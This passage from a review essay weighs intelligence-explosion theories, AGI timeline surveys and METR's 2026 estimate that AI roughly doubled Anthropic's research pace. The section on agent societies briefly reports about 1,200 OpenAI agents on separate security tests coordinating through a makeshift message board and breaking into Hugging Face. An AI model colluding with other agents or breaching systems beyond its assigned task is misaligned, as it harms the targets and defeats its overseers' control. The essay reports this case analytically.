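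The type of explosion also affects how many actors take part. A software explosion needs only existing chips and algorithms, so Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely happen in the United States and might leave a single company far ahead. An explosion that needed better chips would also involve suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would favour countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Yudkowsky's picture of one dominant project therefore best fits a software explosion, while Hanson's picture of a shared economy best fits a full-stack explosion.

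### An explosion of many agents and people

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, in changing teams that they call "centaurs". They reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone, arguing that intelligence has always grown through cooperation. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing let them run institutions that no member fully understood.

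Their experimental evidence comes from their earlier study of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The study found that these models often produce something like an internal debate, in which several points of view question and correct one another. The models became more accurate when the researchers encouraged this debate, and they debated more after training that rewarded only correct answers.

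This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but it doesn't show that an explosion would involve many independent actors, because the whole debate takes place inside one model, which one company may own. The million AI researchers that Chan and colleagues describe are also a society of sorts, but a single company could run all of them. They discuss a case of this kind, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 of its own agents security tests to complete separately, but the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the platform.

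Evans and colleagues are also unfair to earlier writers. They cite Kurzweil for the picture of a single godlike mind, although he expects people in general to merge with machines. They cite Vinge as the source of the singularity idea, but two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence combine people with computers, and he thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of simpler ones. Evans and colleagues' own proposal is close to Vinge's network route, with AI agents in place of the Usenet discussion groups he admired. They argue about who would take part in the explosion but offer almost nothing on how fast it would go. They say that in a sense it "is already here", but they give no growth rate.

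The positions compare as follows:

| Author | What drives the acceleration | How sudden | How many actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine that designs better machines | No figure | One machine is enough to start it |
| Vinge | AI, networks, interfaces or biology | Probably very sudden | From one machine to the whole internet |
| Kurzweil | A long exponential trend, continued by people merged with machines | Gradual, with human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Humanity in general |
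| Yudkowsky, in 2008 | An AI that rewrites itself after a few deep insights | Less than a week, in Hanson's summary | One |
| Hanson | Copies of emulated human brains | An economy that doubles about every month | Many competing owners |
| Christiano | Increasingly powerful AI throughout the economy | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | The wider economy |
| Davidson and colleagues | AI that improves software, then chips, then chip production | Potentially sudden for software, slower for chip production | Possibly one company for software, many countries for chip production |
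| Chan and colleagues | Automated AI researchers who improve software | Ten times today's pace within about 18 months of full automation, if returns stay high | Possibly a single leading AI company |
| Evans and colleagues | Cooperation among people and AI agents | No figure, but already under way | Billions of people and even more agents |

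## When do researchers expect it, and how have their dates fared?

Researchers' dates for machines that match or surpass people range from 2027 to beyond the end of this century. They disagree partly because they are predicting different events. A computer as powerful as a brain, an AI that can do any job, a superintelligence and a singularity could arrive decades apart, so a forecaster who is right about the first can still be badly wrong about the last.

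### Individual forecasts

Good made the oldest prediction in 1965. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Later forecasters tried to be more systematic by projecting from hardware trends when machines would match a brain's computing power. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec, Kurzweil and DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg pioneered this method. In 1988 Moravec put the brain at about 10 trillion calculations per second, and expected a supercomputer to match it by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. By 1998 he had raised the estimate tenfold, but he now expected cheap machines to reach it in the 2020s because hardware was improving faster. Supercomputers passed his first figure by 2002, as he had predicted. None of them could think like a person, so the method had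 not shown when machines would reach human intelligence.

Several people gave much nearer dates in late 2026. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in October that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. In November, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" from about 2030 to 2027. This is a system so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Lifland in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), thinks there is a less than even chance of such a system in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming that nobody slows development.

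| Forecaster | What the date is for | Date | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | Probably before 2001 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power of a brain | 2010 in a supercomputer, 2030 in a personal computer | First date met |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots that surpass people | About 2038 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Computing power of a brain, on a higher estimate, in cheap machines | 2020s | Open |
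| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 | Open |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Human-level AI | Probably after 2040 and before 2100 | Open |
| Marcus, 2026 | Singularity | Not this decade | Open |
| Turner, 2026 | Superintelligence | Possibly late 2027 or early 2028 | Open |
| Lifland, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | Open |
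| Mowshowitz, 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Less than even odds in 2027 | Open |

Only Good's date and the first of Moravec's have passed, and two dates are too few to judge anyone's method. Vinge's and Kurzweil's first dates can be checked within the next four years.

### Early polls and the 2012–13 survey

Well-known forecasters may not be typical, so others have polled larger groups. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, collects several early polls. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. 1% chose ten years, 17% chose twenty, and 25% chose more than fifty.

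Survey forecasts depend heavily on who takes part. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 81% of 123 voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on AGI gave even odds that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040 and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. AI had not changed much in those three years, but the second conference was for people trying to build AGI.

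In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people in four groups to take a survey, and 170 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They avoided words such as "singularity" so that the survey would not be associated with any camp. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

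Müller and Bostrom also asked about the step to superintelligence, which they described as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Group | Replies | Year with even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Chance of superintelligence within 2 years of it | Chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 60% |
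| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 50% |

About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. This affects the answers about superintelligence more than the dates. The median chance of superintelligence within thirty years was 75% across all respondents but 50% among the most cited authors. All four groups thought a jump within two years unlikely, so their view was closer to Kurzweil's gradual transition than to Yudkowsky's week-long one.

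### AI Impacts' surveys since 2016

AI Impacts has since surveyed much larger samples. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions that year were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so the answers are comparable. The surveys define "high-level machine intelligence" more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, requiring that machines be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

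AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, and the Hungarian news site Portfolio described it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In December 2024 the survey team wrote to researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The team received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

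| Year of survey | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence | Years ahead | Even odds that every occupation can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the second. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could take over every occupation. The two dates should therefore be about the same, but in 2024 they were 56 years apart. The survey team doesn't fully understand why. Definitions and wording may explain part of the gap, and some researchers may have imagined society adopting the machines when the question was only whether it could.

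Turning the answers into a single date also requires judgement. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst has to fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 at 90%, 45% and 15%. An analyst who averages the curves will report a 50% chance by 2042, even though two of the three researchers consider it less likely than not.

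The sample could be biased in either direction. A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But AI Impacts' team thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey draws on. The answers were also more than 18 months old when the results were published.

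For these reasons, 2042 is not a very reliable date, but the direction in which forecasts have moved is better evidence. In eight years the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18, with the largest drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT appeared.

None of these dates is for a singularity. A more relevant question is whether the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct. According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each participant answered one of three related questions about the argument. In the first round, in 2016, the respondents were machine-learning researchers who had published at two major conferences. Of those asked directly, 12% called the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half leaned against it, and the 29% in favour were far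 too many to be only Kurzweil's readers.

A smaller poll shows how much dates depend on what researchers think already exists. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% said AI capable of recursive self-improvement already existed, 21% expected it within two years and 35% in three to 25 years. Twenty-two percent thought AGI already existed, although 52% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. With so few respondents, the exact percentages are unreliable.

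### Forecasts of faster progress

Some forecasters have tried to date the acceleration itself. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was whether AI would make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024 (METR, 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*).

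METR measured progress in effective compute, as Davidson and colleagues did. The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The experts' forecast barely changed, rising to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Both groups would have learned little from a similar success on day-long research tasks, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

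They disagreed much more about what would follow. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the median superforecaster gave a probability below 0.5% and the median expert one above 18%. The gap remained even when they assumed that AI progress would accelerate threefold or tenfold. The experts generally took threefold progress to imply AGI, whereas the superforecasters were divided on this and expected technical limits and human intervention to prevent extreme effects. Eighteen people can't represent a field, and some of them may have understood the definitions differently. Still, the pilot shows that people can agree on how fast AI will improve and disagree sharply on whether the result would be a singularity.

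The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cited these figures in February 2026 as evidence that experts disagree about how much automation will speed up AI research. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. That is still below the pilot's threshold of a threefold rate for two years.

The Forecasting Research Institute also repeatedly surveys a standing panel of AI experts. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the panel's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be a very large effect but not necessarily a singularity, since the last century's equivalent isn't considered one.

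### AI Futures' changing dates

The AI Futures Project published its best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent later that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, later said that its members' own forecasts were somewhat later than the scenario's dates when it was published. The median forecast for AGI from Eli Lifland, a member of the group, was 2031.

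The group then moved its dates back, and by the end of 2025 its model put superintelligence in 2034, as reported in The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. Lifland's median for AGI had moved to 2035. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also lowered its estimate of the odds of fully automated AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast.

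Forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's revenue was still growing tenfold a year. It calculated that if events continued at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, AI would be able to replace a company's human programmers in 2028.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's dates slightly and introduced a new method. The group estimated how many times as fast AI makes software engineers, subtracted 1 and projected that the result would grow exponentially. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the result is 0.5. Three doublings would raise it to 4, meaning engineers would be five times as fast. The group still allowed for a wide range of outcomes. In September, CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert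 says* gave an estimate of one to ten years for superintelligence.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made the largest revision, on 10 November 2026. Its contributors all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which the contributors calculate that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

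They checked the new date in several ways. A straight-line extension of recent progress in "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated points to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work point to mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up.

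Several of these results use the same recent evidence, much of it from one company, so their agreement is weaker than it looks. The February date has a further problem. Before METR's report, the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. A model that gives such low odds to what then happens is probably wrong somewhere, and keeping only the few simulations that match doesn't fix it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main result.

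Other forecasters reacted to the same report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the investigation, finds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), his view was an outlier, and most people who worry about such risks still thought them more likely to be a few years away. Mowshowitz thought some of his colleagues were overreacting and asked why they had needed METR to tell them what AI companies had been saying for months.

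During 2025 Lifland moved his dates four years later, and in 2026 he moved them sharply earlier, though the dates were for slightly different events. Both changes followed the latest evidence on the speed of progress. That is reasonable, but it means a slow year could move the dates later again.

### Is it always twenty-five years away?

A common complaint is that human-level AI has been a generation away for as long as people have predicted it. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute tested this on 95 predictions made since 1950 that gave a date. Over a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Recent predictions closely resembled old ones that had already failed, and experts' predictions were much like everyone else's. Müller and Bostrom, citing related work by both men, write that predictions cluster around "in 25 years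 or so" no matter when one asks.

The finding about experts is the weakest. It depends on who counts as an expert, and critics have objected to how Armstrong and Sotala separated experts from non-experts. The data also came from people who had chosen to predict in public. AI Impacts later cleaned up the same data and found that these people expected human-level AI sooner than similar people who answered surveys.

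AI Impacts' surveys are a better test of whether the predicted date keeps receding, because their questions stayed nearly the same. In 2016, researchers put machine intelligence 45 years ahead, in 2061. If they had still put it 45 years ahead in 2024, their answer would have been 2069, but it was 2042. The predicted date has moved earlier, so this forecast can't be dismissed on the grounds that its date keeps receding.

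A related charge is that people predict the singularity will come just before they expect to die, so that it can save them. The writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law, partly after the computer scientist Pattie Maes, who had noticed the pattern among her colleagues. Kurzweil is the obvious person to suspect, because he will be 84 in 2032, the year he expects death from ageing to end.

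But there is little evidence that forecasters in general choose dates within their own lifetimes. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign of this, and AI Impacts found almost no correlation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait. The most cited researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey were older than the average academic, yet their median date was ten years later than that of participants at the AGI conferences. Chalmers, born in 1966, allowed for dates as late as 2100. A date about 25 years away will also fall within the lifetime of most people in mid-career, whatever their motives. Even if Kurzweil's hopes did influence his date, critics would still have to answer his argument from computing power.

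### Recent forecasts have been too slow

Forecasts of particular achievements are easier to score than forecasts of human-level AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked AI researchers' predictions of when machines would reach milestones such as playing poker at championship level. The predicted dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, usually by only a little.

Since 2025, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% a year early and 94%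 by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total passed $100 billion in July.

Superforecasters did worst in Todd's comparison, along with the general public. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on an advocacy website about the dangers of AI, reports that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that it did so in July 2025. This is a reason to give their 8% estimate in METR's pilot less weight than the name "superforecaster" suggests. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months.

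He attributes his errors mainly to AI improving faster from 2024 onward. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, as it did, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one.

His timing probably exaggerates the bias a little. In October 2026 he could already see which forecasts for the end of the year were too low, but he couldn't yet be certain that any were too high. He acknowledges that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. The underestimates mostly concern test scores and sales. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

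The largest apparent error is in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have yet to validate the proof. If the proof holds, a forecast less than two years old was about 28 years too late. The same researchers gave 2042 as the date for machines that can do every task. Such machines may also arrive sooner than forecast, but mathematics is a poor guide to how much sooner, because a machine can check a proof far more easily than it can check a business plan or a medical treatment.

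## What does AI's present share of AI research show?

An intelligence explosion requires that AI's help with AI research makes AI improve faster, and that this speed-up grows with each generation of systems. By November 2026 there was plenty of evidence that AI helps with the research, fairly good evidence from one company that it makes progress faster, and very little evidence on whether the speed-up grows with each generation.

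AI can help with research without speeding it up. A researcher who spends most of the week waiting for experiments may use AI all day and gain little. A speed-up also needn't compound. If AI doubles the pace of progress once, three years bring as much progress as six did before. If the pace instead doubles every year, three years bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth. Both cases bring two years' worth in the first year, so that year's progress can't show which one is happening.

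Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. Reasoning models came from a change in how developers train models, and that change could have sped up progress even if AI had written none of the developers' code.

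### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Anthropic's model Claude reached that level on 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did not reach AL5 in any area. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky.

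The 26% doesn't translate directly into speed. If those tasks took up 26% of the total time and Claude did them instantly, the rest would still take 74% of the original time, so research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the remaining tasks.

OpenAI's figures suggest that its models still need a lot of supervision. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay from September 2026, futurist and novelist Ramez Naam examines the company's data on its internal research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without human intervention only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July's result was similar to the average.

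AI models look much more capable on benchmarks. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could do 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. Using Epoch's rule of thumb for converting benchmark scores into task lengths, Naam gets about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times the length in OpenAI's own data. He admits that the tasks are different, which may explain part of the gap. But to build its successor alone, an AI would have to complete a long series of real research tasks, many of which take people weeks or months, and on OpenAI's figures it would fail early.

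The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

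Even a real twelvefold gain might only double the overall pace. That would happen if it sped up about 55% of the work while the other 45%, such as waiting for training runs, took as long as before.

METR had reasons to distrust such reports. In a survey on AI use that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey gave little information about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

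### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR needed a measure of results to find out whether research is going faster. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The staff examined test scores for released and unreleased models, computing power, headcount and records of AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

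The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before. METR also based its overall judgement on the interviews and on evidence that it couldn't publish.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 |
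| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The curve looks very different with the unreleased models included. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with no other change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule that out. But outsiders can't test those models, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that even METR did not have unrestricted access to them.

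The figure of 1.4 is harder to explain, and METR offers two possible explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies', in which case the pooled comparison would be the misleading one. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae, and that the index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check.

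The choice of index may matter too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself, while progress in advanced mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's index more closely because coding skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. That is reasonable, but computers can check code, so a doubling there could overstate progress on research problems with no clear right answer.

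The pace therefore seems likely to be somewhat faster than before, and twice the old pace is a reasonable central estimate. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The pace rose to 1.9 times its old value, and 80% of that 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project used this figure to move its forecasts earlier.

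The guess is much less certain than the measurement. METR is confident that the computing power used to train models did not start growing faster and so can't explain the change. The interviews and staff surveys are also consistent with AI having doubled the pace. But METR says other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and its 80% figure is very uncertain. Nobody ran a comparison with similar teams working without AI.

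Some critics suspected that money was the real cause of the faster progress. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of a lack of rigour or observed that Anthropic's spending on computing power seemed to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Spending could be growing that fast without contradicting METR. If computing power grows tenfold every year, it may cause most of each year's progress, but it can't explain why the pace of progress doubled unless its own growth sped up. METR rules out such a speed-up only for training compute. More computing power for experiments, or for running AI agents, could still have contributed.

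Employees told METR that AI sped up their research mainly by assisting them and made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, summarised METR's conclusion as saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If METR is right, AI accelerated research well before it could replace researchers. A loop of this kind still depends on people to choose what to work on.

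The public can't check most of this reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. METR's team also disagreed somewhat, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

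### What Anthropic had said before

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the private version's central estimate was just under two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From its figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

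METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

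Anthropic's and METR's numbers are closer than the argument suggests. Anthropic's public statement was about the speed-up from AI, whereas METR's 1.9 covers every cause. The part that METR attributes to AI, about 1.7, is also below two. In September, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. With intervals as wide as METR's, none of these figures clearly shows whether AI's contribution is above or below two. Readers who heard only "not yet" also missed that Anthropic thought the speed-up was close to two.

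Anthropic's position then shifted. According to Hyperdimensional, the company told prospective investors a few days before METR published that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR's Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic had already met that definition. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

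### Does the speed-up compound?

METR's data cover one year of faster progress, which is too short to distinguish a lasting doubling of the pace from the start of runaway acceleration. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer models, which could be an early sign that progress is still accelerating, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Claude leads a growing share of the work, which shows that AI is helping more but not that each gain leads to a larger one.

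Naam believes the gains will mostly shrink. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction analogy, that would mean each improvement now leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 others. Naam still expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology, and he thinks AI will one day improve itself without human help. But he doubts that even this would lead to runaway improvement without a major conceptual breakthrough.

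He separates five types of self-improvement, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway to superintelligence. The three in between involve increasing autonomy but still have diminishing returns. He sees real progress in making researchers more productive and in using powerful models to train and improve smaller ones, but nothing resembling a runaway. METR's finding can't refute him, partly because a company whose researchers work twice as fast is an example of his mildest type. For other uses of the term "recursive self-improvement", he recommends a guide by Tom Cunningham.

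He argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating, but METR's report is evidence that it was, at least inside Anthropic. His other arguments are about whether an acceleration can reinforce itself, and they depend on assumptions that nobody has yet tested properly.

The largest disagreement may be over how much more a huge number of AI researchers can do than a small number. In his October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that many agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster, but that their advantage on harder problems often shrinks very quickly and may disappear. Jones's exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 0.7, a million times as many researchers produce about 16,000 times as much research. If it is 0.2, they produce about 16 times as much. Chan and colleagues' forecast of a rapid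 acceleration relies on the labour of millions of AI researchers, so it would look very different at the lower value. Naam concedes that he has less experimental data than he would like, and he extrapolates a long way, from groups of about 100 agents to a billion.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas focus on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises their work. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

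That conclusion is compatible with an explosion, because progress can still accelerate if better AI adds research faster than ideas get harder to find. Garicano and Imas's finding therefore can't settle the question without an estimate of how much research better AI adds. Rising costs are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since companies spend much of their money on chips as well as people.

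Computing power could hold back the loop even if AI labour became plentiful, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate implied. METR looked for such limits at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence against an imminent slowdown, but METR isn't confident in it. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

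Data is the most disputed of these limits. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI-made training data works well in mathematics and coding because a model can generate many problems, keep those whose answers check out, and pass them on to its successor. Most other work has no such check, and the article argues that AI will probably need new methods to learn as much from few examples as people do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is closer to mathematics than this suggests. Noahpinion quotes him as saying that both offer plenty of "low-hanging fruit" to a system with incredible persistence, so he expects AI to get very good at improving itself as suddenly as it got good at mathematics.

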